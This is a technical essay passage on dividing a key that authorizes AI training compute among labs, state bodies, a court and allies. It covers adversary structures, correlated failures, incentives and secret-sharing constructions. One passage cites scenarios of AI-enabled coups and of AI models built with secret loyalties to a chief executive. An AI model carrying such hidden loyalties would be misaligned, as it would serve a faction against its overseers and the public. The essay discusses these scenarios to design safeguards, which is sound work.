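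*General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation* (Brazitikos and Zikas, 2024) also considers an adversary that drops some of a holder's messages without controlling the holder or reading the messages. An allied government whose connection was jammed would appear to be refusing to sign, even if it had signed on time.

Leaking threatens safety, because corrupt holders can pool their shares, and refusing threatens availability. The designers can therefore list the sets of possible leakers separately from the sets of possible refusers. The derivation of Q2 still works with one list in each role. A suitable rule exists exactly when no set from the first list combines with a set from the second to include every holder.

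Separate leaking and refusing lists can reduce the number of coalitions that must be authorized to guarantee availability. The designers might fear that the lab and the state would secretly pool their keys, but see no harm in both of them refusing, since a run that neither wants need not happen. F1 then stays on the leaking list but comes off the refusing list, while F2 and F3 remain on both, so {A1, A2, C} no longer has to be authorized. The start rule with only {L1, L2, A1, A2} added is safe against all three sets and available against F2 and F3. No run can start without a signature from a lab office, which also means the lab can block every run by withholding both its signatures.

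Lying is harder to place. In the two-of-three example with the secret 7, one false share made the result 6, which is neither an unauthorized start nor a refusal. An early model, which Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1998) presented in *Trading Correctness for Privacy in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, sets a separate numerical limit for each kind of corruption. Some of its claims about error-free protocols were too generous, as the same three cryptographers acknowledged a year later. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues (2008), in *MPC vs. SFE*, give the condition for error-free joint computation as

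3a + 2p + f < n,

where at most *a* parties lie, *p* leak and *f* refuse. Among seven holders, one of each is tolerable, since 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Two liars and one refuser are not.

The 1999 model replaces the numbers with lists. Each entry is a pair of sets, one for the parties who lie and one for those who leak at the same time. For example, ({S1}, {S2, C}) would mean that S1 may lie while S2 and the court leak. Beerliová-Trubíniová and colleagues add a third set for the parties who refuse, and find that the combination behaves in a way not seen in the simpler models.

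The paper's example has four parties and three possibilities: party 1 leaks, party 2 lies while party 4 refuses, or party 3 lies while party 4 refuses. The four can still compute any function once. Party 4 collects the inputs and does the calculation. If party 4 refuses, party 1 takes over, because party 1 is not leaking in either case where party 4 refuses.

But the same four parties cannot keep a shared secret for later use with no risk of error. Party 1 might leak its data, so that data alone must not determine the secret. If party 4 then stops responding and parties 2 and 3 contradict each other, party 1 may be unable to tell which of them is lying. A split compute key has to last for months or years, so it faces this harder requirement. The proof relies on the liar making a lucky guess, so it doesn't rule out schemes that accept a very small chance of error.

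### What Q2 allows when holders only leak

Hirt and Maurer introduced Q2 for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs and reveal nothing beyond what the result implies. The seven holders might use such a computation to check whether a lab's confidential training plan exceeds a limit that the state keeps classified. If corrupt parties follow the procedure and only pool what they see, the parties can compute every function securely against an adversary with unlimited computing power exactly when Q2 holds.

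To see why Q2 is necessary, suppose two fail-prone sets together include every holder. The holders then form two camps, either of which might pool everything it sees, so the problem reduces to two people computing together when either may be spying on the other. Suppose each has a private bit, 0 or 1, and they want to learn only whether both are 1. A person whose bit is 0 must learn nothing about the other's. Neither can therefore send anything that depends on their own bit until they know the other's is 1, so neither can send the first such message.

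A technique from Fitzi and colleagues shows why Q2 is sufficient in the example. For each pair of fail-prone sets, Q2 guarantees a holder outside both. A1 is outside F1 and F2, C is outside F1 and F3, and L1 is outside F2 and F3. Each of these holders belongs to only one fail-prone set, so whichever set is corrupt, at most one of the three leaks. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed in 1988 that three parties can compute any function securely if at most one of them leaks. The other four holders therefore divide their inputs among A1, C and L1, which do the computation. Neither state body could replace any of the three, because each belongs to both F1 and F2.

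For longer lists, Fitzi and colleagues use four imaginary parties. The real holders jointly play each one, using a protocol that withstands a different three quarters of the list. Corrupting any one fail-prone set then compromises at most one imaginary party, which the protocol among the four can tolerate. The work grows polynomially with the number of fail-prone sets. They also prove that for some adversary structures, the work of any protocol must grow exponentially with the number of parties, but this is not an obstacle with seven holders and three fail-prone sets.

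Joint computation does not require Q2 if the holders rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, meaning they assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the adversary to solve. Beerliová-Trubíniová and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that such protocols tolerate any number of leaking parties short of all of them. These assumptions cannot make a key-sharing rule safe if it authorizes a coalition whose members might all leak, because their shares are enough to recover the key.

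The conditions in *MPC vs. SFE* imply that Q2 is still enough if leaking parties may also stop responding partway through, provided that nobody lies. If parties may lie, error-free computation requires Q3, the stronger condition that no three fail-prone sets together contain every holder. Smith and Stiglic show that Q2 is enough even against liars if the parties accept a tiny chance of error and have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message.

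## Deciding which coalitions to fear

So far, F1, F2 and F3 have been assumptions without justification. Finding reasons for them is easier if we start from what the holders have in common than if we go through 128 coalitions one at a time, because whoever controls a shared element may control every holder who depends on it.

### Common causes

Four kinds of link between keyholders matter most. An employer can order its staff to sign. An authority that appoints and dismisses officials can pressure them. A government can use its laws to compel anyone in its jurisdiction. A flaw in a supplier's product can expose every holder who uses it. The designers list the holders who share each link, and each group is a candidate for the adversary structure.

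| Link | Holders who share it | In the adversary structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Employed by the lab | L1, L2 | yes, as part of F1 |
| Appointed by the executive | S1, S2, C | yes, this is F2 |
| Subject to the home country's law | L1, L2, S1, S2, C | no |

Shared interests link the members of F1 and F3 more than formal ties do. The lab and the state in F1 may both want to beat a rival country, and the two allies in F3 may depend on the same foreign protector.

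Both the start rule and the 5-of-7 rule let the five members of the home-country group start compute. If the designers added this group to the list, Q2 would fail, because F3 contains the only two holders outside the group. They would have to either require an ally's signature for every run, which would let the two allies together block everything, or accept that the home country can start compute alone. By leaving the group out, they assume that an executive who has captured the court has not also won over the lab. An adversary structure can express this assumption because it need not contain the union of two coalitions it lists. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance on General Hybrid Adversary Structures* gives an example: either all the Linux machines fail or all the Windows machines do, but never both.

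Candidates can also come from studies of who might want to misuse the compute. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group could seize power with AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In the example, a project leader might control {L1, L2} and a head of state might control F2, so together they would control the whole home-country group.

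Forethought also describes AI systems with secret loyalties. A chief executive could have these loyalties built into successive generations of models until other institutions adopted the models. If the court and the state bodies used the lab's AI to vet requests, {L1, L2, S1, S2, C} would have another common cause. These scenarios suggest coalitions to consider but do not show how likely any coalition is.

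Designers can also start from the rule and ask what the members of each of its eight minimal coalitions have in common. If L1, S1 and C keep their keys in the same make of secure hardware, for example, one flaw in that product could be enough to start compute. The remedy is to buy different hardware, and designers can calculate how varied the seven holders' hardware must be so that no single supplier's failure can start or block compute.

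Two suppliers are too few, because their customers would together include every holder, which Q2 rules out. Under the start rule, three suppliers are enough:

- one for L1, S1 and A1
- one for L2, S2 and A2
- one for C

None of these groups can start compute, and the holders outside each group can start it without them.

### Sixteen holders in a grid

Holders are often linked in more than one way. Cachin (2001), in *Distributing trust on the Internet*, designed an architecture for services that run on many servers, some of which an attacker may control. His example has 16 servers, one for each combination of four sites and four operating systems. Keller (2020), in *Generalized Quorums for Consensus*, works through the example with sites such as Tokyo, Zurich and Haifa, and systems such as Linux and Windows NT.

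The design tolerates the simultaneous corruption of every server at one site and every server with one operating system, which is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 servers because one server belongs to both groups. Corrupt servers may send false messages, so the list must satisfy Q3. Any three fail-prone sets cover at most three sites and three operating systems, leaving at least one server uncovered, so Q3 holds. A threshold on the same 16 servers must satisfy 3f < 16, so it tolerates at most five corrupt servers. Alpos (2023) makes the same comparison of seven with five in *Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions*.

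For compute keys, the sites could become four countries and the operating systems four kinds of institution. The design would then survive the capture of one whole country together with, say, the courts of all four, perhaps because all the courts had bought the same faulty signing device:

| | Lab | Regulator | Court | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | honest | honest | corrupt | honest |
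| Country 2 | corrupt | corrupt | corrupt | corrupt |
| Country 3 | honest | honest | corrupt | honest |
| Country 4 | honest | honest | corrupt | honest |

Tolerating seven corrupt holders in this pattern means giving up protection against some smaller coalitions. Under the formula Keller reproduces, the grid covers a coalition if at most one country has more than one corrupt holder and at most one kind of institution does. It therefore doesn't cover the four regulators and courts of countries 1 and 2, because both countries and both kinds of institution have two corrupt holders. The grid leaves out 396 of the 1,820 possible coalitions of four, while the threshold covers every coalition of up to five.

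The grid's advantage also depends on corrupt holders being able to lie. If they can only leak or refuse, Q2 is sufficient, and a 9-of-16 rule is safe and available against any seven holders, including every coalition the grid covers.

Larger grids tolerate the loss of more servers. Keller shows that 28 servers, spread across seven sites and four operating systems, can survive the loss of two sites and one system. That is 13 servers, where a threshold allows nine. With seven sites and seven systems, 49 servers can survive the loss of two sites and two systems, which is 24 servers, against 16 for a threshold. Keller's figure of 28 for this loss double-counts the four servers that are at a lost site and also run a lost system.

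Institutions may not fill a grid as neatly as servers do. If country 4 had no frontier lab, there would be 15 holders and one empty place. Three fail-prone sets could then cover the other three countries and the other three kinds of institution. Together they would include every holder, so a single gap is enough to break Q3.

### When the start rule is safer

The running example has a similar trade-off. Suppose each of the seven holders is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that corrupt holders cooperate. The chance that at least one lab office is corrupt is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the chance is the same for the state bodies. The chance that the court or both allies are corrupt is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109. Under the start rule, corrupt holders can start compute with probability 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.109, or about 0.39 percent. Under the 5-of-7 rule, which requires at least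 five corrupt holders, the probability is about 0.02 percent.

The comparison changes if one fail-prone set is already colluding and every other holder is still corrupt with probability 0.1.

| Already colluding | Corrupt holders can start compute: start rule | Corrupt holders can start compute: 5-of-7 rule |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.39% | 0.02% |
| F1, lab and state | 10.9% | 27.1% |
| F2, state and court | 19.0% | 5.2% |
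| F3, allies | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The start rule is safer than the 5-of-7 rule only against F1, the collusion it was written to stop. The holders in F1 can meet the 5-of-7 rule with any one of the remaining three holders, but to meet the start rule they need the court or both allies. The holders in F2 need two more holders to meet the 5-of-7 rule, but only one lab office to meet the start rule.

The choice therefore depends on how likely F1 is. If the alternative to F1 is that each holder is independently corrupt with a probability of 10 percent, the two rules are equally safe when F1 has a probability of about 2.3 percent, and the start rule is safer above that. If each holder's probability of being corrupt is 1 percent, the two rules are equally safe when F1 has a probability of about 0.02 percent. The more trustworthy the holders are individually, the more the comparison depends on whether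 they might collude as a bloc.

On these figures alone, a 6-of-7 rule would beat both the start rule and 5-of-7. It gives corrupt holders a 0.0006 percent chance when corruption is independent and a 2.8 percent chance after F1. But it is easy to block. If each holder is independently unavailable with probability 0.1, it stops compute 15 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for the start rule and 2.6 percent for 5-of-7.

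### Evidence that failures come together

Few specialists defend the assumption that components fail independently as a description of real systems, although it makes the arithmetic easy. Alpos quotes Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, who called the assumption that component failures are uncorrelated "absolutely unrealistic". Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz consider thresholds appropriate for independent failures but not for malicious ones (*Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services*, 2002).

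*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence, drawn from the published documentation of systems that claim to divide trust among several parties. Some systems did so properly, but coordinating the parties took a lot of work. Meta, for example, at first needed months to bring each new advertiser into a joint computation. Other systems still had a central point of attack. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers split each signing key across several secure devices, but a single company installs and maintains all the devices, and customers cannot check how it set them up. Firms that supply ready-made blockchain nodes create a similar problem, since an attacker who breaks into one firm may gain control of many nodes.

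If one contractor installed the signing devices for all seven holders of a compute key, the full set of holders would be fail-prone, because a corrupt contractor could compromise every device. Q2 would then fail, whatever the treaty said about courts and allies.

Dauterman and colleagues propose letting outsiders audit the arrangement. Each party's secure hardware would report which code it was running, and a public log that nobody could alter would record every change. They recommend using hardware from different makers, but there are so few that some parties in a large group would have to use the same one. Their audit would also miss a bug in code that every party runs. The survey shows how systems come to have common points of failure but does not measure how often they fail together, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether the probability of F1 is above or below 2.3 percent.

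### Holders who respond to incentives

Adversary structures and probabilities both divide holders into honest and corrupt, as if corruption were a fixed property, but it can depend on the threats or bribes a holder faces. An allied government might refuse to authorize a dangerous run until the lab's home state threatened to withdraw its troops, and an official might turn down a small bribe but accept a larger one.

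One response is to model every holder as self-interested. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that each holder wants above all to learn the secret and, after that, wants as few others as possible to learn it. Under these assumptions, Shamir's scheme fails when all holders are supposed to send their shares at the same moment, because nobody sends one. Sending a share doesn't help a holder get the others' shares, and if exactly *t* − 1 others send theirs, a holder who withholds its own learns the secret while those who sent do not.

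More rounds do not help if everyone knows which is the last. No one has a reason to send anything in the last round, so there is nothing to lose by staying silent in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start. Halpern and Teague solve this by hiding the end. In their protocol for three holders:

1. Each holder secretly tosses a biased coin, and together they work out whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing the individual tosses.
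2. If it is odd, each holder with heads sends its share. Either all three holders send, and everyone learns the secret, or only one does, and nobody learns it.
3. If nobody has learned the secret and nobody has cheated, the dealer issues fresh shares and they begin again. If anyone has cheated, the honest holders stop for good.

A holder who is supposed to send its share cannot tell whether the other two are about to send theirs. If heads come up one time in five, a holder who withholds its share learns the secret alone about 6 percent of the time and otherwise ends the process with nothing. The process then takes an expected 625 steps. If holders are more strongly tempted to cheat, heads must be rarer and the process takes longer. The method extends to any threshold rule with at least three holders, but no such protocol exists for two holders who must both take part. *Fairness with an Honest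 Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) later presented a protocol that needs only two rounds of communication, by assuming that a few holders are simply honest.

This work answers only the part of the objection about getting selfish holders to cooperate when they are supposed to. As *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* points out, the work does not consider holders who cooperate without authorization, which is the main fear with a compute key. Its assumption about motives may fit rivals who each want to be the only one with a set of model weights, but fits the start of a training run less well.

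*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) offers a closer model. Its examples include a council approving a project and officials launching a nuclear missile, where the holders use the key without needing to learn it and where failing to act may be the better result. In the model, holder i gains Nᵢ if the action goes ahead, whoever took part, and loses c by taking part. If no holder is indifferent, there are two kinds of stable outcome. In one, a minimal authorized coalition acts, and each member gains more than c from the action. The coalition is minimal because any extra participant would do better by staying out. In the other, nobody acts, which is stable as long as no holder who would gain more than c can authorize the action alone.

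A bribe or a threat changes what a holder gains by signing, so someone who wants compute to start needs to persuade only the cheapest minimal coalition. If every holder has a price of 1, that costs 3 under the start rule and 5 under a 5-of-7 rule. Raising the court's price to 10, or even making it incorruptible, raises the cost under the start rule only to 4, because the two allies can sign in its place.

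### Pricing a betrayal

Penalties could raise these prices. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, study committees that jointly hold a decryption key and may sell access to it. In their model, which works for any access structure, a penalty deters a coalition exactly when it is at least as large as everything the coalition could gain from one leak, including the value of later access. Suppose access to compute is worth one unit a week for a year. If one leak at the start opens all 52 weeks, the penalty must be at least 52 units, but if each leak works for only one week, one unit is enough. This favours weekly licenses over a long-lived key, provided the holders cannot hand over the signing keys themselves.

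Lin and colleagues also show how to find the cheapest set of deposits that deters every authorized coalition. Suppose each such coalition could gain v from a leak. Under 5-of-7, each holder can deposit v/5, for a total of 1.4v. The start rule needs at least 2v, because {L1, S1, C} and {L2, S2, A1, A2} have no member in common and each must have v at stake. The two lab offices could cover the full 2v by depositing v each, since no run can start without at least one of them. That would suit an agreement in which governments and courts refused to post bonds.

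The model assumes that leaks become public and that somebody can collect the penalty. If investigators trace only one leak in ten, the penalty has to be ten times as large. Small coalitions are also harder to catch. *TEE-BFT (2025)*, which models collusion among data centre operators, gives each conspirator an independent risk of detection. If that risk is 10 percent, the chance that at least one conspirator is caught is 27 percent in a group of three and 41 percent in a group of five.

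Another approach is to turn the conspirators against each other. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) designed a form of secret sharing in which colluding holders produce evidence that any of them could take to a judge. In the example, the judge could not be C, which might be among the colluders. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) considers conspirators who respond by making binding agreements to punish informers. It proves that no whistleblowing scheme is unconditionally secure against such agreements, although a small deposit by honest participants can defeat conspirators who put up a much larger one.

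According to an abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), the guarantee of Dziembowski and colleagues depends on a more basic condition, that there is no large coalition of parties who trust one another. Two state bodies under the same minister, and a court that the minister controls, may have no reason to inform on one another. Designers who rely on incentives therefore still have to decide which holders are likely to form a coalition, again by looking at their employers, appointing authorities and jurisdictions.

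### Coalitions missing from the list

However carefully the designers choose, the real conspirators may be a coalition they left out. Guarantees that depend on the adversary structure then no longer apply, but the access structure still decides who can start compute. The running example leaves 105 coalitions off its list. Under the start rule, they divide as follows:

- 22 can neither start compute nor block it, such as {L1, A1}
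- 38 can block it but not start it, such as {L1, L2, C}
- 45 can start it, such as {L1, S1, C}

The first 60 still cannot start compute, even if nobody suspected them. Their shares also reveal nothing about a decryption key if the key was split with the same guarantee as Shamir's scheme. Designers who exclude more coalitions than they fear gain some protection against their own mistakes, but they also make authorization easier to block.

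Procedures that the holders run together may offer no such margin. In the earlier example of a joint computation, A1, C and L1 processed everyone's private inputs on the assumption that at most one of them would leak. If L1 and A1 pool what they see, they can recover those inputs, including the limit the state wanted to keep classified, even though they could not start a run together.

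## Building shares for any rule

A refused coalition learns nothing about a split key only if the dealer can split the key to match the rule. Shamir's scheme does this for threshold rules, but the start rule isn't a threshold rule. Cryptographers have known since 1987 how to split a key for every access structure, but not how long the shares must be. Work published in August 2026 settled a large part of that question.

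A scheme has to meet two requirements. *Correctness* means every authorized coalition can compute the key from its shares. As in Shamir's scheme, *secrecy* means that the shares of any unauthorized coalition have the same probability distribution whatever the key is.

Seven holders make for long calculations, so a smaller rule with one holder in each role is easier to follow. A lab L, a state body S, an ally A and a court C may start compute under the rule

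L and S and (A or C).

Three of the 16 coalitions are authorized: {L, S, A}, {L, S, C} and all four holders together. The key is a single bit s. A dealer can share a longer key one bit at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and adding a bit is the same as subtracting it.

### One piece for each maximal refused coalition

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki published the first general method in 1987. It starts from the *maximal unauthorized coalitions*, those that would become authorized if any other holder joined. The small rule has three: {L, S}, {L, A, C} and {S, A, C}. The dealer splits the key into random pieces that add up to it, one for each of these coalitions, and gives each piece to every holder outside its coalition.

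| Coalition to keep out | Piece | Holders who receive it |
|---|---|---|
| {L, S} | p₁ | A and C |
| {L, A, C} | p₂ | S |
| {S, A, C} | p₃ | L |

If the key is 1, the dealer might toss coins to get p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, then set p₁ = 0 so that the sum is 1.

Every unauthorized coalition is contained in a maximal one, so none of its members has the piece made for that maximal coalition. The other pieces are random bits that reveal nothing about the key without the missing one. An authorized coalition is not contained in any maximal unauthorized coalition, so for each piece it has a member outside the corresponding coalition, and that member has the piece.

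In this example, each of the four holders stores one bit. Under the start rule, one piece goes to each of the minimal blocking coalitions {L1, L2}, {S1, S2}, {C, A1} and {C, A2}, because each consists of the holders outside one maximal unauthorized coalition. The court (C) stores two pieces and everyone else stores one.

Other rules require many more pieces. Under 5-of-7, the maximal unauthorized coalitions are the 35 four-member ones, so the dealer makes 35 pieces and each holder stores 15 of them. Shamir's scheme needs only one share per holder for the same rule. With 16 holders, a rule can have as many as 12,870 maximal unauthorized coalitions.

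### Following the formula

A year later, Benaloh and Leichter showed how to read the shares off a formula. The dealer starts with the key at the top of the formula and passes it down:

- At an "or", every branch receives a copy of the value.
- At an "and", the branches receive random values that add up to it.
- When a value reaches the name of a holder, it becomes one of that holder's shares.

For the small rule, the dealer writes s = a + b + c, gives a to L and b to S, and gives c to both A and C. The earlier method produces the same result. Benaloh and Leichter note that it amounts to using a formula in which "and" joins brackets that contain only "or", and the small rule already has that form.

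The start rule doesn't, because its last bracket contains "A1 and A2". Following the formula saves a share here. The dealer again writes the key as a + b + c, but also splits c into d + e for the two allies. Suppose the key is 7, with arithmetic modulo 11 as in the Shamir example, and the dealer picks a = 4, b = 9 and d = 3. Then c must be 5, since 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, and e must be 2.

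| Holder | L1 | L2 | S1 | S2 | C | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The coalition {L1, S1, C} adds 4 + 9 + 5, and {L2, S2, A1, A2} adds 4 + 9 + 3 + 2. Both sums are 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Each holder stores one number from 0 to 10, so the start rule needs shares no longer than Shamir's. The numbers modulo a prime form a *field*, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Cryptographers measure shares by counting field elements, and the start rule needs one per holder.

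The proof of secrecy works upwards from the smallest parts of the formula. If a coalition fails an "and", it fails at least one branch. It knows nothing about that branch's random value, so it knows nothing about the sum. If it fails an "or", it fails every branch. The dealer used fresh randomness in each one, so combining shares from different branches doesn't help either.

The table also shows that L1 and L2 have identical shares and that the two allies can add theirs to get the court's, which the access structure leaves out. A record of which numbers were combined therefore would not show which lab office took part, or whether the court did. An agreement that needs this information would have to require each holder to sign its contribution with a separate personal key.

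A formula can also include thresholds, which the dealer handles with Shamir's scheme. The amended 5-of-7 rule, which requires a lab office and a state body among the five, becomes "5-of-7 and (L1 or L2) and (S1 or S2)". Lab offices and state bodies then store two field elements each, and the other three holders store one each. The combined rule, which adds {A1, A2, C} and {L1, L2, A1, A2} to the start rule, takes a little more storage. Its three parts, joined with "or", mention holders 14 times in total. Each ally stores three field elements, and no one stores more.

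### Shares as rows of a matrix

In both methods, every share is a sum of multiples of the key and some random numbers. A scheme with this property is a *linear scheme*, and the dealer's instructions fit in a table of multipliers. For the small rule, let r₁ and r₂ be two random bits:

| Holder | Multiple of s | Multiple of r₁ | Multiple of r₂ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | r₁ |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | r₂ |
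| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | s + r₁ + r₂ |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | s + r₁ + r₂ |

The multipliers form a matrix with four rows and three columns. Karchmer and Wigderson introduced such labelled matrices in 1993 as *monotone span programs*. A coalition is authorized exactly when it can multiply each of its rows by some number and add the results to get the target (1, 0, 0), which represents the key with no random bits left in it.

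The rows of L, S and A pass the test:

(0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 2), which is (1, 0, 0) modulo 2.

The same sum applied to the shares gives the key. The coalition {L, A, C} has only two different rows, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). By adding rows, it can also produce (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), but not the target.

A coalition that fails the test also learns nothing about the key. Suppose the dealer had flipped both the key s and r₂ but kept r₁. L's share, r₁, would be the same, and so would the shares of A and C, because flipping two of the three terms in s + r₁ + r₂ leaves the sum unchanged. Every way of sharing a 0 therefore has an equally likely counterpart for sharing a 1 that looks identical to {L, A, C}. By linear algebra, such a change exists whenever a coalition cannot produce the target, so in a span program every coalition learns either the whole key or nothing.

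Shamir's scheme is also a span program. The line f(x) = s + ax from the two-of-three example gives the rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), one for each holder. The shortest formula for that rule using only "and" and "or" is "(1 and 2) or (3 and (1 or 2))", which mentions holders five times. A matrix can therefore have fewer rows than any such formula has mentions, and the holders store one field element for each row.

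Linearity also lets holders of shares in two secrets add their shares locally to get shares in the sum, which helps make it possible to sign with a key that nobody reassembles.

Software can write these matrices. Fehr (2025), in *Linear Codes for Secret Sharing*, compared two ways of doing so, using rules from Stellar, a blockchain in which each computer states its own nested thresholds for whom to rely on. The first method, working down the nested thresholds, took time proportional to the number of entries and produced a matrix of 21 rows and 12 columns for one real configuration. The second, searching for a scheme with the shortest possible shares, became impractical beyond about 15 participants.

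### Pads and masked keys

Each method so far needs a short description of the rule, and some rules have none. *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026) gives a linear scheme that works directly from the access structure and keeps shares within a fixed limit however irregular the rule is. The scheme divides the holders into two sides. One side stores copies of the key hidden by random numbers called *pads*, and the other stores the pads.

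For the small rule, L and S go on the masked side, and A and C go on the pad side. The dealer makes one random pad for each subset of {A, C}, including the empty one, and gives it to the pad-side holders *not* in that subset.

| Pad | Holders who receive it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w(∅) | A and C | 1 |
| w(A) | C | 0 |
| w(C) | A | 1 |
| w(AC) | nobody | 1 |

The dealer then makes one masked copy of the key for every subset of {L, S}. To mask the copy for a subset U, the dealer goes through the subsets T of {A, C} and adds the pad w(T) whenever U and T together would be unauthorized. The lab alone is unauthorized whichever of A and C join it, so its copy includes all four pads. L and S together are unauthorized only when neither A nor C joins them, so their copy includes only w(∅). With the key s = 1, the copies are:

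| Masked copy | How the dealer computes it | Value | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(∅) | s + w(∅) + w(A) + w(C) + w(AC) | 0 | A and C, in full |
| m(L) | the same sum | 0 | L |
| m(S) | the same sum | 0 | S |
| m(LS) | s + w(∅) | 0 | split between L and S |

To split m(LS), the dealer gives L a random bit r, say 1, and gives S the bit m(LS) + r, which is also 1. The finished shares are:

| Holder | Contents of the share | Value | Length |
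|---|---|---|---|
| L | m(L), r | 0, 1 | 2 bits |
| S | m(S), m(LS) + r | 0, 1 | 2 bits |
| A | m(∅), w(∅), w(C) | 0, 1, 1 | 3 bits |
| C | m(∅), w(∅), w(A) | 0, 1, 0 | 3 bits |

In the authorized coalition {L, S, A}, L and S add their halves, 1 + 1 = 0, to recover m(LS). A supplies w(∅) = 1, and removing it from m(LS) gives 0 + 1 = 1, the key.

The unauthorized coalition {L, A, C} has every pad except w(AC). Removing the three pads it knows from m(L) gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so s + w(AC) = 0. Either both bits are 0 or both are 1, and the two cases are equally likely because w(AC) was a fair coin toss. L's other bit, r, doesn't help without S's half.

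The general proof follows the same two cases. Let U be the masked-side members of a coalition and T its pad-side members.

*Correctness.* Suppose the coalition is authorized. Its members can put together the masked copy for U, or read it from a pad-side member's share if U is empty. The dealer included a pad w(T′) in that copy only if U ∪ T′ is unauthorized. By monotonicity, T′ then cannot contain all of T, so some member of T is outside T′ and has w(T′). The coalition can therefore remove every pad. If T is empty, U is authorized on its own, and its copy has no pads.

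*Secrecy.* Suppose the coalition is unauthorized. No member has w(T), because the dealer gave it only to pad-side holders outside T. The coalition can assemble masked copies only for subsets of U. By monotonicity, each of those subsets is unauthorized when joined with T, so each copy includes w(T). The coalition therefore sees the key only with the same unknown random number added to it, and a different key with a correspondingly different w(T) would leave what the coalition sees unchanged.

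Under the small rule, this scheme uses 10 bits in all, while the formula uses four. Its advantage is the limit on size. If *n* holders divide as evenly as possible, no share exceeds

2^(⌈n/2⌉ − 1) + 1 field elements,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up. The exponent is about n/2 rather than n because the dealer makes pads and copies only for subsets of each half. For seven holders the limit is nine field elements, whichever of the 2.4 trillion rules they choose. For 16 holders it is 129.

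### Rules that need longer shares

Each holder's share must be at least as long as the key, unless the holder is redundant. A holder who isn't redundant can make some unauthorized coalition authorized by joining it. Before the holder joins, the coalition's shares leave every key possible. The added share determines which key is correct, so it must have at least as many possible values as the key. A scheme is called *ideal* if every share is exactly as long as the key. Threshold rules and the start rule have ideal schemes.

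Four holders are enough for a rule that has none. Suppose that four governments have three treaties, between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and between 3 and 4. Each treaty lets its two parties authorize compute together, and no other pair may. Benaloh and Leichter prove that the shares cannot all be as short as the key:

1. Suppose that they are, and fix government 1's share. Each possible share for government 2 then gives a different key, because the two can compute the key together but government 1 alone can rule none out.
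2. For each of these combinations, exactly one share for government 3 fits, because governments 2 and 3 can also compute the key.
3. It must be the same share every time. Otherwise governments 1 and 3 could rule out some keys by comparing their shares, and they are not an authorized pair.
4. Government 1's share therefore determines government 3's, so government 1 can take government 3's place beside government 4. But {1, 4} is not authorized.

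The best possible scheme has shares 1.5 times as long as the key. To share a key of two bits, the dealer uses a different formula for each bit:

- first bit: (2 and (1 or 3)) or (3 and 4)
- second bit: (1 and 2) or (3 and (2 or 4))

Both formulas express the same rule, but government 3 appears twice in the first and government 2 appears twice in the second. Governments 2 and 3 each get three bits, and governments 1 and 4 each get two.

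*Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026) gives two facts that show why no scheme can do better. In both, one unit of information is the length of the key. First, when a holder joins an unauthorized coalition and makes it authorized, their share adds at least one unit to what the coalition already has. Second, if either of two holders could do this for the same coalition, their shares must have at least one unit in common that the coalition lacks.

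Now suppose that government 1's share is known. Government 3's share adds at least one unit, since it would do so even if government 4's share were also known. Government 2's share then adds at least one more, because it completes {1, 3}. A third unit comes from the information that the shares of governments 2 and 3 have in common with government 1's share, because either government 1 or government 3 could complete a coalition containing only government 2. The shares of governments 2 and 3 together therefore contain at least three units, so one of them has at least 1.5.

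Nobody has a full description of which rules have ideal schemes. *Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes over Small Domains* (Beimel, Ben-Efraim and colleagues, 2026) calls this a longstanding open problem. For linear schemes, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Existence of Ideal Linear Secret Sharing* (Chen, Xu and Tang, 2026) gives a test. It builds a matrix equation from the rule that has a solution exactly when an ideal linear scheme exists. The slow search in Fehr's comparison uses an equation of the same form.

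The unavoidable share length grows with the number of holders. László Csirmaz proved in 1997 that for some rules with *n* holders, any scheme, linear or not, must have one share about n/log n times as long as the key. In his talk *Secret Sharing Schemes* (Csirmaz, 2008), he listed raising this bound by a factor of log n as an open problem. He had derived the bound from Shannon's inequalities, the basic inequalities of information theory, and he suggested trying newer inequalities that do not follow from them.

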